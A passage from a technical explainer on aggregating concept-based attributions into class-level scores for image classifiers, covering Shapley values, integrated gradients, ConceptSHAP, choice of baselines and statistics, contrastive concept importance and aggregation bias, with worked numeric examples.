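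Using the output or the loss as the payoff can give very different Shapley values across a whole dataset. If grass raises the zebra probability equally in photographs of zebras and of horses, its average effect on the output is positive, but it lowers the loss on the zebras and raises it on the horses. Within one class the difference nearly disappears, because every image has the same correct label and the usual classification loss is minus the logarithm of that label's probability. The loss payoff is therefore an output payoff with the log-probability as the output.

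*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses the probability of each example's correct label as the game's payoff. The resulting Shapley values, averaged over the data, add up to the accuracy of a model that samples its answers from its predicted probabilities, minus its accuracy without any features.

### Absolute values and variances

The argument fails if the class score is not an average of image payoffs. We can see what changes by returning to the two zebra photographs from the linear example, where stripes contributed 6 and 3, the horse-like body 3 and 4, grass 2 and 0, and water 0 and −2.

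| Concept | Mean contribution | Mean absolute contribution | Shapley value of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Horse-like body | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Grass | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Water | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The mean contributions add up to 8, the average rise in the logit. The mean absolute contributions add up to 10, which does not correspond to any change in the class's average logit. Taking absolute values before averaging stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling, so the result is no longer the Shapley value of the averaged payoff.

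In the last column, the payoff is the variance of the logit across the class when only the concepts in S are present. Variance is the average squared distance from the class mean, which changes with S and depends on every image, so no image has a payoff of its own that could be averaged. (The Sobol index of a single image also measures variance, but across random weakenings of its concepts.) When the logit is a sum of contributions, a concept's Shapley value for the variance is the covariance between its contribution and the total. The horse-like body gets a negative value because it contributes more to photograph B, which has the lower logit. A concept that contributes 6 to every image would get zero.

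*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) treats output, variance and loss as three payoffs for different questions. It shows that the variance splits into separate effects only if the features are independent. Otherwise, covariances between effects distort the result, as they do for the horse-like body.

Even the plain mean can fail if the baseline comes from the same images. If the baseline for stripes is the class average of 1.5 units, stripes contribute +1.5 to photograph A and −1.5 to photograph B, and the mean is zero. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) proves a general version for agents that learn by trial and error. If absent features are averaged over the same distribution of situations as the Shapley values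 themselves, every feature's mean Shapley value is zero, both for the agent's choice of action and for its predicted reward.

They attribute this to the efficiency axiom, but that axiom only makes the values sum to zero. The individual values are zero because every subset of features has the same average payoff. A class score based on signed means therefore needs a baseline from outside the class, such as images of all classes.

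### Integrated gradients as a Shapley value

Return to the score u₁²u₂, now for a single image with coefficients (1, 1) and a baseline of zero:

| Method | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The slopes of the score are 2u₁u₂ and u₁². At the image they are 2 and 1, so gradient times input gives 2 and 1. On the line from the baseline to the image, both coefficients equal t, so the slopes are 2t² and t², which average 2/3 and 1/3. The square doesn't affect the Shapley value, which uses only the scores with each concept fully present or fully absent.

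Sundararajan and Najmi relate the two methods by cutting each concept into q equal pieces, treating every piece as a player, and computing Shapley values for all the pieces. When the pieces are added in random order, both concepts grow in small steps. As q increases, these random paths concentrate around the straight line that integrated gradients follows. In the example, the pieces of the first concept get a total of 2/3 − 1/(6q), which is 0.5 for whole concepts, 0.583 for halves, 0.65 for tenths and 2/3 in the limit. Economists call the limit the Aumann–Shapley value and use it to divide the costs of goods that come in continuous amounts.

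Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy the same basic axioms, including completeness and linearity, but only integrated gradients satisfies *proportionality*. This axiom requires contributions to be proportional to the coefficients when the score depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For example, if the score is the cube of the sum and the coefficients are 5 and 1, integrated gradients gives contributions of 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

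The Shapley value also needs the network's output for combinations such as full-strength stripes with no animal, which the network may never have seen.

The same linearity argument applies to integrated gradients. Their mean over the class's images is the Aumann–Shapley value of the class's average score, treated as a function of the fraction of each concept that is present.

### ConceptSHAP

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the Shapley value to a different payoff, which is how well a set of concepts alone predicts the class. They call the method ConceptSHAP.

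The calculation first splits the activation into parts, such as the 49 locations of a 7 × 7 grid. For each part, it takes the dot product with every concept direction, sets values below a threshold to zero and rescales the results to unit length. Together these numbers are the image's concept scores. A small network, ρ, then turns the scores back into an activation, which passes through the original network's unchanged upper layers. (Yeh and colleagues write g for ρ, but here g is the class function.) In their experiments, ρ has two layers with 500 hidden units.

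With acc(ρ, S) for the accuracy that this achieves using only the concepts in S, acc(f) for the original accuracy and a_r for the accuracy of random guessing, the concept-set completeness is

$$\eta(S)=\frac{\max_\rho\,\mathrm{acc}(\rho,S)-a_r}{\mathrm{acc}(f)-a_r}$$

Suppose the network is 90% accurate, guessing is 10% accurate, and predictions from the concepts are 70% accurate. Completeness is then (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. The formula measures accuracy against the true labels, not agreement with the network, so completeness could be 1 even if the predictions from the concepts had as many errors as the network's but on different images.

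The ConceptSHAP score of a concept is its Shapley value, computed with the same formula as before but with η(S) as the payoff. The scores add up to the completeness of the full set if the empty set has completeness zero.

Yeh and colleagues use exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 if an odd number of concepts are present, to show why sets of concepts need to be considered. Suppose each concept is present in half of the images, independently of the others. Predicting the output from all but one of the concepts is then no better than guessing, so η is 0 for every incomplete set and 1 for the full set. When concepts are added in a random order, only the last one raises η. Each of the m concepts is equally likely to be last, so each has a Shapley value of 1/m.

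In the per-image output game for XOR, with two concepts, both present, and a baseline of zero, the output is 0. Adding either concept raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so each has a Shapley value of 0. ConceptSHAP instead gives each concept ½, because it credits concepts for the information they provide, and knowing that a concept is absent can be as useful as knowing that it is present.

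### Does each subset get its own map?

By definition, yes. The completeness of S uses the best map for S, so ρ has to be refitted for every subset.

Yeh and colleagues reuse the map fitted to all classes instead of refitting it for each class. For class j, they measure accuracy only on images labelled j, subtract the accuracy of random guessing on those images, and divide by the same denominator as in the overall score. The class scores, weighted by each class's share of the images, then add up to the overall score. This holds for every subset of concepts only if the class scores use the map that is best for that subset over all the data.

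The paper does not state whether its code follows the definition. It mentions KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression on a sample of subsets, but does not say whether ρ is retrained for each subset. Using one map for all subsets and setting the missing scores to zero would take much less compute, but it would measure how well that map works on inputs it was not trained on.

An image's payoff for the subset S can be defined as 1 if the map fitted to S leads to the right label, and 0 otherwise. The average payoff is then the accuracy. Shapley values are linear in the payoffs, so ConceptSHAP is still a rescaled mean of per-image Shapley values when the map is refitted for each subset. But refitting makes each image's payoff depend on a map fitted to all the other images.

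Suppose a photograph shows a zebra on grass, and the dataset has equal numbers of zebras and cows. Stripes identify the zebra, and a guess made without any concepts is right half the time. If most of the zebras stand on grass and most of the cows in barns, grass alone also gives the right answer, so stripes and grass each have a Shapley value of ¼. Replacing the barn photographs with photographs of cows on pasture makes grass more common among cows, so grass alone now gives the answer "cow". The value of grass falls to −¼ and that of stripes rises to ¾, although the zebra photograph and the network haven't changed.

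Refitting can also give a positive score to a concept that the network ignores. In one version of the coloured-bar data, red appeared in 60% of one class and 40% of the other but did not affect the network's output. A refitted map could predict the class from colour with 60% accuracy. If the network makes no errors, colour alone has a completeness of 0.2, while orientation has a completeness of 1 with or without colour. Colour would then get a ConceptSHAP score of 0.1. Keeping the upper layers fixed does not prevent this, because ρ can map "red" to an activation typical of the class in which red is more common.

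Covert and colleagues distinguish between the predictive power that a given model draws from a set of features and the power that the best possible model could draw. The two are equal in some cases where the model is already optimal. ConceptSHAP lies between them because it refits one part of the model and keeps the rest. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn that the Shapley values can be wrong if a refitted model suits some subsets better than others. A map with 500 hidden units might have this problem too.

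### Results on shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find concepts, by training the directions and ρ together. They add a term that rewards each direction for having nearest examples that are similar to one another, and penalises directions that resemble each other.

One test of the new method used artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Twenty people looked at the nearest examples for each direction and named the shape they had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes from the new method's directions, compared with an average of 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for ACE, an earlier method that clusters image segments. This test did not evaluate the importance scores.

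In photographs of 50 kinds of animals, the method found 70 concepts, or 53 after removing near-duplicates. One that appeared to represent grass scored highly for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

The experiment on film reviews lets readers compare ConceptSHAP scores with effects on the output. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a network that labels reviews as positive or negative. Yeh and colleagues then added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. Before the change, the average prediction was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

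| Concept | ConceptSHAP | Prediction after adding phrases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, direct criticism | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| 2, milder negative wording | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3, discussion of plot | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4, strong praise | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

The two measures rank the concepts differently. Concept 2 has the highest ConceptSHAP score but moves the prediction much less than concept 1, and concept 4 has the lowest score but the second-largest effect. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. This is plausible, since a concept adds accuracy only on reviews that the others would get wrong. The four scores add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97. Yeh and colleagues do not explain the gap, which could come from a nonzero completeness for the empty set or from approximation.

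### What to put in place of an absent concept

A game that keeps the network fixed must replace the value of each absent concept. Fumagalli and colleagues consider using a fixed baseline, values from randomly chosen images (the *marginal* approach), or values only from images that match the present concepts (the *conditional* approach). If the class function is linear, the marginal approach is equivalent to a baseline at the mean. If the concepts are independent, the marginal and conditional approaches are equivalent.

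When concepts are correlated, the conditional approach can credit a concept that the network ignores, as in the diabetes model. Suppose each unit of stripes adds 3 to the logit and grass adds nothing, but the two have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. For a photograph with one unit more than average of each, a baseline at the mean gives stripes 3 and grass 0. Under the conditional approach, knowing only the amount of grass raises the expected amount of stripes by 0.8 units, and so the expected logit by 2.4, if expectations change linearly. Grass then gets 1.2 and stripes 1.8. Unlike the baseline values, the conditional values reflect which concepts occur together as well as how the network uses them.

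Frye and colleagues found the same difference in a network that predicts income from census data. Under the marginal approach, marital status mattered more than the person's relationship to their household. Under the conditional approach, the two were equally important because they are closely correlated. But the marginal approach evaluated the network on impossible people, such as a husband who has never married.

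Such combinations can completely hide a function's dependence on a feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function, defined on a ring of data points, that clearly depends on a feature even though the feature's Shapley value is zero at every point.

A smaller example shows how values can cancel. Two concepts appear together in half of the images, and the other half contain neither. The score is 0 with neither concept and 1 with both. It would be 1 with only the first and 2 with only the second, but these combinations never occur. Adding the first concept changes the score by +1 if the second is absent and by −1 if it is present. Under the marginal approach, the first concept's Shapley value is zero in every real image, so its mean absolute value is also zero. Its Shapley value would be 0.5 in an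 image with only the second concept.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature can safely be discarded if its mean absolute Shapley value is small when computed on data in which each column has been shuffled separately. With concepts, this means separately shuffling each concept's coefficients across images. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, however poorly it approximates the true Shapley values.

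Correlation also affects how credit is divided. If two concepts carry the same information, removing either one alone changes little, so both look unimportant. Shapley values split the credit between them, but the ranking then depends on how finely the dictionary divides a concept. Suppose stripes are worth 0.6 and a horse-like body 0.4. If the dictionary contains two identical stripe concepts, each gets 0.3 and the body ranks first. Treating the copies as one player restores the stripes' value to 0.6.

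Frye and colleagues propose *asymmetric Shapley values*, which use only feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the census example, sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The class value is still the mean of the individual values if every example uses the same orders.

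### The cost of exact values

A game with k concepts has 2^k subsets, and each subset requires one run of the upper layers per image. This is feasible for ten concepts, which require 1,024 runs per image, but not for the 53 animal concepts, which would require about 9 × 10¹⁵.

Marzouk and colleagues studied whether better algorithms can avoid this growth. They prove that baseline and marginal Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear models, decision trees and sums of trees, both for one input and averaged over a broad family of data distributions. For several types of neural network, computing exact values is intractable under standard assumptions of complexity theory, even with a single baseline. Averaging over a dataset cannot make the general problem easier, because the dataset may contain only one input, and the average is then that input's Shapley value.

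*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) examines which property of a network makes exact Shapley values hard to compute. For networks whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1, computing them takes polynomial time if the width is bounded, but remains hard if only the depth is bounded. This suggests that taking concepts from a layer close to the output does not by itself make exact computation easy, since the few remaining layers can still be wide.

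In practice, users estimate these values by sampling. Covert and colleagues draw a random example and a random order, add the features one at a time, and record how much each reduces the loss. The variance of the estimated class values is inversely proportional to the number of draws. Linearity makes this efficient because each draw can use a new image, so no single image needs accurate values. ConceptSHAP with refitting benefits much less because it must train another map for each new subset before scoring any images.

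## Choosing the statistic that turns image scores into a class score

Whichever method produces the contributions, the user still has to reduce a long list of them, one per image, to a single class score. TCAV takes the share of positive values and ICS takes a mean. Other statistics are possible, and they can rank the same concepts differently. Suppose three concepts contribute the following amounts to a class's logit in five images:

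| Concept | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Here are five possible class scores for each concept:

| Class score | A | B | C | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive values | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | How often the concept raises the logit |
| Signed mean | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | How much the concept adds to the average logit |
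| Mean absolute value | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | How far the concept moves the logit on average, up or down |
| Maximum | 1 | 6 | 3 | How much the concept adds in the image where it adds most |
| Share of first places | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | How often the concept adds more than any other |

Every concept comes first on at least one statistic. A user who wants the concept that the class's average logit depends on most needs the signed mean, which picks B. The maximum is more useful for finding out whether a concept can ever dominate a prediction. Small changes in the definition can also change which concept comes first. If we rank the concepts in each image by absolute value, C takes 60% of the first places instead of A.

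The signed mean of C is zero, the same as for a concept that the network ignores. The mean absolute value separates the two cases but doesn't explain why C's signs are mixed, which may be due to interactions with other concepts. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, use both statistics and keep a channel of a sensor recording only if the absolute value of its signed mean and its mean absolute value are both high. If we kept only concepts in the top two on each statistic, we would keep only B in the example. On artificial data with 20 informative and 20 uninformative channels, one version of the method kept 19 informative channels and no uninformative ones. It kept only 4 informative channels when the baseline was all zeros instead of an average of the classes. The rule suits data reduction better than explanation, because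 it would discard C, the concept that moves the logit most.

The maximum depends on a single image and can only grow as the user adds more. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele et al., 2025) instead uses a high quantile, such as the 90th percentile over the training images, so that outliers do not determine the score. But at the 90th percentile, a concept that contributes to fewer than 10% of the images scores zero, however large its contributions are. The timestamps, which appear in 1% of the melanoma images, would therefore score zero.

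Ranking contributions makes images with very different logits comparable, but it ignores how large the contributions are. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports a rank-based score alongside separate measures of magnitude, direction and linear relationship. The score is the harmonic mean of a feature's ranks by absolute contribution, which gives extra weight to top ranks. A feature that ranks 1st for one example and 100th for another has an arithmetic mean rank of 50.5 but a harmonic mean rank of about 2.

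### Frequency and effect

If a concept contributes nothing to images that lack it, its mean contribution is a product:

$$\text{mean over all images}=\text{share of images with the concept}\times\text{mean where it occurs}$$

For B this is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and for A it is 1 × 1 = 1. We can't tell from the product alone whether a concept is strong but rare or weak but common. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) makes this criticism of single importance numbers in general. In its model of mortality, blood protein level had little global importance but was one of the most important features for some individuals. The paper recommends plotting the contributions for all individuals instead of only their average.

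A high total is also weak evidence of consistency. *ConEx* (2026) aggregates a concept's attributions over positions and images, and takes a high value as a sign that the concept contributes consistently to the class, as "blue eyes" does for Siberian huskies. If the aggregate is a sum or a mean, a high value doesn't imply consistency, since B has a higher mean than A but contributes to only one image in five.

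In Visual-TCAV, De Santis and colleagues average an occasional concept's scores only over the images that contain it, so the class score doesn't reflect how often the concept appears. On the five images, this method would give B a score of 6 instead of 1.2. It can also reverse a ranking. Suppose pews appear in 30% of church photographs and contribute 0.4 there, while steeples appear in 60% and contribute 0.3. Pews rank first when each concept is averaged only over the photographs that contain it, but over all photographs steeples contribute 0.18 and pews only 0.12. Reporting a concept's frequency separately from its mean over the images that contain it avoids having to choose between the two averages.

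To do this, the user has to decide which images contain the concept. With NMF, the user could count the images with a nonzero coefficient, although a tiny coefficient would then count as much as a large one. PCA coefficients are almost never exactly zero, so every concept would appear to occur in every image.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) compares both kinds of average for named image regions, such as a dog's eyes. The method averages an ordinary pixel attribution map over each region, then combines the results across images. "Relative" aggregation uses only images in which the software finds the region, while "absolute" aggregation gives a missing region an attribution of zero and ranks it last.

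Ranking missing regions last favours regions that the software finds often. Suppose every image has eight detected regions, so a missing region ranks 9th. A region that ranks 2nd in half of the images and is missing from the rest has an average rank of (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5, worse than a region that always ranks 5th. Hinns and Martens found that six attribution methods largely agreed on the important regions of Chihuahuas. They warn that this agreement can be misleading, because all six methods used the same detected regions.

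In another experiment, they trained networks to tell horses from zebras and added watermarks to some of the zebra training images. They then measured attributions on test images that all had a watermark, so the frequency of watermarks in training did not directly scale the scores. The watermark's influence became clear once 15% of the zebra training images had one, although test accuracy stayed fairly stable up to 25%. Beyond that point, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the gap in accuracy between test images with and without watermarks grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points, by which time the network relied on the watermark alone. A rank can therefore reveal a shortcut early, but once it is close to 1 it can barely improve, even if the network comes to rely on the shortcut much more.

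### Noise and frequent concepts

Noise in the contributions favors frequent concepts when the class score is a sum of absolute values. Suppose a concept has no effect, but its estimated contributions in the images that contain it are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1. Their average absolute value is about 0.8, and adding more images doesn't reduce it. If the concept appears in every image, its score averaged over the class is 0.8, which is higher than the 0.5 for a concept that really contributes 5 in each of 10% of the images. A signed mean largely cancels independent errors, but not errors in a shared concept direction, because these can shift the contributions in many images in the same direction.

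*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) describes the same problem for words in text classifiers. Its local method labels an occurrence of a word an *anchor* if the classifier usually gives the same answer when that word is kept and other words are changed at random. Counting a word's anchors favours common words, which have many anchors by chance. If the count is divided by the word's number of occurrences, the score favours rare words, because a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets the maximum score.

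They propose a compromise based on a model in which an anchor is genuine with probability α. For α = ½, the score is twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchor occurrences. The following made-up counts assume 1,000 anchors and 100,000 non-anchor occurrences in total:

| Word | Occurrences | Anchors | Anchors per occurrence | Compromise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10,000 | 60 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
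| disappointed | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.100 |
| narrower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.002 |

Only the compromise ranks "disappointed" first. On real toy reviews that a classifier judged genuine, the ten words with the most anchors included "the", "to", "this" and "was". Dividing the number of anchors by occurrences produced words such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The compromise removed all of these and kept "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", but its top ten still included "not", "but" and "it".

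To compare the scores, Mor and colleagues deleted the top words from the documents and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. The score per occurrence did worst, and counting anchors did about as well as the compromise. This test favours frequent words, since deleting a word that appears in one document can hardly change an average over thousands.

### Which images to include

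A class score also depends on what "images of the class" means. Kim and colleagues use images labelled "zebra" for TCAV, while *CRAFT* uses images that the network classifies as zebras. Another option is to use only images that the network classifies correctly. Suppose stripes and a horse-like body contribute the following amounts to the zebra logit:

| Photograph | Network's answer | Stripes | Horse-like body |
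|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra 1 | Zebra | 5 | 5 |
| Zebra 2 | Zebra | 6 | 4 |
| Zebra 3 | Horse | 1 | 6 |
| Striped sofa | Zebra | 7 | 0 |

| Images included | Mean for stripes | Mean for body |
|---|---|---|
| True zebras | 4 | 5 |
| Predicted zebras | 6 | 3 |
| Correctly classified zebras | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The body ranks first among true zebras, and stripes rank first in the other two groups. True zebras show which concepts contribute to the logit when the animal is present, including when the network misclassifies it. Predicted zebras show which concepts contribute when the network answers "zebra", including for the misclassified sofa. Using only correct predictions excludes both kinds of error, so a shortcut that mainly causes mistakes is harder to find. Selecting images by the network's answer also tends to raise the scores of concepts that support the class, because images in which those concepts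 contribute little are less likely to be selected.

### Adding up within one image

Many methods aggregate once before they reach the class level. A convolutional network has many channels at each position of an image, and an attribution method may give every one of them its own score. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, show that the ranking can depend on how the user adds up these scores. They compare two positions, each with scores for two channels:

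| Sum over channels | Scores (1, −1) | Scores (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0 | 0.8 |
| Absolute values | 2 | 0.8 |
| Positive values only | 1 | 0.8 |

Only the signed sum preserves the completeness axiom, so the totals still add up to the change in the logit. The absolute sum measures activity regardless of direction. The positive sum, which Visual-TCAV uses, measures support for the class and ignores evidence against it.

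Discarding negative values can make an explanation look better without making it more accurate. On 752 ImageNet photographs, Kim, Han and Kwak built attribution maps from weights for each position, first keeping negative weights and then setting them to zero. For ResNet50, the share of positive attribution that fell on the object rose from 0.44 to 0.58. The correlation between the attributions and the drop in the logit when pixels were blanked out barely changed, from 0.078 to 0.082. For VGG16, the correlation fell slightly.

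Averaging over positions also gives different results from summing. Suppose a dog's eyes cover 50 pixels with an attribution of 0.02 each, and its body covers 5,000 pixels with 0.001 each. The eyes have the higher average, but their total is 1 and the body's total is 5. Hinns and Martens rank regions by average attribution, which may help explain why the eyes came first for Chihuahuas. They take the absolute value only after averaging, so positive and negative attributions within a region cancel.

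### Class weights in concept bottleneck models

Aysel and colleagues study concept bottleneck models in which each class score is a weighted sum of concept values. The two measures of a concept's importance in these models, the class weight and the weight times the concept's value, differ in what they measure as well as in how many images they describe. The weight is how much the class score changes when the concept's value increases by one, whether or not the concept ever appears in the class. A concept with a weight of 3 and an average value of 0.1 contributes 0.3 to the class score on average, while one with a weight of 0.5 and an average value of 2 contributes 1.

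Aysel and colleagues tested a model that recognises 200 bird species from 112 concepts, with concept directions providing the values. For each test image, they checked whether the top-ranked concept was present according to human annotations:

| Ranking by | All test images | Correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| Concept value | 84.3% | 85.4% |
| Weight × value | 49.3% | 55.4% |

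Ranking by value does best because it reflects only what the model detects, not what affects the class. The low figures for weight times value are harder to interpret because the concept values in this model are dot products, which can be negative, and a negative weight times a negative value gives a positive contribution. The absence of a white throat may therefore raise a species' score. This counts as an error in the test because the concept is not in the image. But some mismatches are probably real failures, because many concepts occur together and their directions are hard to separate.

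Another limitation of class weights is that only the differences between a concept's weights for different classes affect predictions. Adding the same number to a concept's weight for every class changes all the logits for an image by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A negative weight can therefore become positive without changing any prediction.

### Contrastive concept importance

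*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) attributes the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. For a target class *a* and an alternative class *b*, this margin is g_a − g_b. The paper applies integrated gradients to the concept coefficients, with zero as the baseline. A positive score means that the concept favours the target over the alternative.

They take their concepts from the penultimate layer, where the score reduces to the contribution formula with a difference of weights:

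$$\mathrm{CCI}_i(x)=u_i\,v_i\cdot(w_a-w_b)$$

In the earlier example of two zebra photographs, stripes contributed 4.5 to the zebra logit on average, the horse-like body 3.5 and grass 1. Suppose we also know their average contributions to the horse logit:

| Concept | Zebra logit | Horse logit | Margin, zebra minus horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 4.5 | −1.5 | 6 |
| Horse-like body | 3.5 | 5.25 | −1.75 |
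| Grass | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The body is strong evidence for *zebra* when we look at that logit alone, but it favours *horse* when we compare the two classes. Grass supports both classes equally, so it does not help to separate them. Visser and colleagues plot the effects on the two logits separately, which distinguishes a concept like grass from one that affects neither class.

"From Single Inputs to Whole Classes" defines two class-level scores, the signed mean and the mean absolute value, over a chosen group of images, such as those predicted as the target class or those that the network confuses. In the paper's experiments, the two can differ only in sign. NMF coefficients are never negative and the other factor in the formula is fixed, so a concept favours the same class in every image where it occurs. Choosing different images can change the size of its score but not its sign. At earlier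 layers, or with PCA, positive and negative contributions could cancel in the signed mean.

The main example is beagles and English foxhounds, two similar breeds that a ResNet50 often confuses. Of the ten concepts extracted from beagle images, concept 9 was important for *beagle* in general but mattered much less for the choice between the breeds. Concept 2 clearly favoured *foxhound*, even though it came from beagle images. Several important concepts raised both logits, so part of their effect cancelled. When the alternative was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more concepts raised the beagle logit with little effect on the ridgeback logit.

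The comparison with ordinary importance changes the attribution method as well as adding the contrast. Visser and colleagues use the Sobol-based scores from *CRAFT*, which have no sign, for the general ranking, but use integrated gradients for the contrastive scores. The separate plots of the two logits are better evidence for the value of the contrast because they use the same attribution method throughout.

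They also tested the rankings on 202 pairs of classes. For each pair, they removed the two highest-ranked concepts from the original activation by subtracting its projection onto their directions, and measured how far the margin moved in the predicted direction. Removing concepts by contrastive importance moved it further than removing random concepts. It also moved it further than removing concepts by the general ranking, especially for concepts that favoured the alternative class. The advantage should be largest for these concepts, because a ranking by importance for *beagle* cannot single out concepts that favour *foxhound*.

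The result is partly expected, since the contrastive scores measure contributions to the same margin that the test uses. It is not guaranteed, because subtracting a projection from the activation also removes whatever the concept shares with overlapping concepts, so the effect can differ from that of setting one coefficient to zero. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the scores, because the concepts reproduce the activations imperfectly, but they found the order and signs reliable.

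Extracting concepts only from the target class also limits the explanation. A feature that is typical of foxhounds and rare in beagles may be missing from the beagle concepts, even if the network uses it to tell the breeds apart. Making foxhounds the target class would produce a different set of concepts rather than the same scores with opposite signs.

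## Images of one class that are recognised for different reasons

Averaging over a class can hide that a network relies on a concept at all. Suppose a network recognises mountain hares by their camouflage. The coefficient u₁ measures how light the fur is compared with the average image, u₂ does the same for the background, and the hare logit is u₁u₂. A white hare on snow has coefficients (1, 1) and a brown hare on heather has (−1, −1), so both get a logit of 1.

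| Fur, u₁ | White hare | Brown hare | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1 | −1 | Mean 0, TCAV score 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | Mean 0.5 |

The sensitivity to fur is u₂, so lighter fur raises the white hare's logit and lowers the brown hare's. Reversing the fur colour of either hare would change its logit from 1 to −1, but a user would conclude from the TCAV score and the mean sensitivity that fur has no consistent effect.

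Integrated gradients detects the reliance on fur colour. On the line from zero to the brown hare, the slope with respect to the fur coefficient falls from 0 to −1 and averages −½. The coefficient changes by −1, so its contribution is ½. The white hare gets the same contribution, so this value doesn't distinguish the two images, although lighter fur would help the network recognise the white hare and hinder it with the brown one.

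Contributions can also cancel in the mean. If the class includes two hares in the wrong coat for the season, with coefficients (1, −1) and (−1, 1), fur contributes −0.5 to each, and its mean contribution over all four images is zero.

### Aggregation bias and the spread of effects

Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, discuss this problem for ordinary input features under the name *aggregation bias*. Their example is a function of three independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1:

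$$Y=0.2X_1-5X_2+10X_2\,\mathbb 1[X_3>0]+\text{noise}$$

The slope of Y with respect to X₂ is −5 when X₃ is negative and 5 when it is positive, so the average slope is zero. A plot of average effects therefore suggests that X₂ does not matter. RHALE also reports the standard deviation of the individual slopes, which is 5 here, and plots their distribution, which shows one group at −5 and another at 5.

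RHALE estimates the spread of a feature's slopes by dividing the feature's range into bins and computing the mean and standard deviation of the slopes in each bin. With 100 examples and 20 equal bins, each bin has about five examples, too few to estimate either well. In a wide bin, the average slope may change across the bin, which inflates the standard deviation. For y = x² between 0 and 1, all examples with the same x have the same slope, 2x, so the true spread is zero, but a single bin would give a standard deviation of 0.58. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that the measured variance is the true variance plus the mean squared deviation of the average slope within the bin. Their algorithm therefore uses wide bins only where the average slope is steady.

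The zebra logit's sensitivity to stripes may vary across zebra photographs because some have so many stripes that the logit has levelled off, or because stripes interact with another concept. The standard deviation over the whole class combines both effects, so it doesn't show how much of the variation comes from each.

A model can also rely on a feature whose effect has a small spread. RHALE gives X₃ a mean and a standard deviation of zero, and Gkolemis and colleagues conclude that X₃ is unrelated to the output. But when X₂ is 0.5, moving X₃ from just below zero to just above it raises Y by 5. The slope does not reflect this jump because Y is flat in X₃ everywhere else. A concept that switches another concept's effect on or off could go undetected for the same reason.

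Some methods treat the spread in a concept's importance across images as noise. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained on images and text to find 50 images that show a concept, then hides the concept in each one and records the fall in the predicted probability. It divides the mean fall by the standard deviation of the falls to mark down concepts it has located badly, but this also marks down concepts that matter in only some of the images. If hiding a concept lowers the probability by 0.6 in half of the images and by nothing in the rest, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.3 and the score is 1. A concept that lowers it by 0.04 in half of the images and by 0.06 in the rest scores 5.

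### One occluder for the whole class

*Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2020) objects more broadly to class scores such as TCAV's. A gradient describes the network only near one image, unless the rest of the network is linear. Analysing each image separately and then reporting a summary statistic also ignores what the images of a class have in common. A collection of local explanations may therefore not describe the network's general behaviour.

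Their alternative, Attacking for Interpretability (AfI), works on the whole class at once:

1. Find one small pattern δ, the *occluder*, that changes the network's answer when subtracted from any image of the class. It should still work after slight noise and rotation.
2. For each neuron, average the fall in its activation over the images. Set negative averages to zero.
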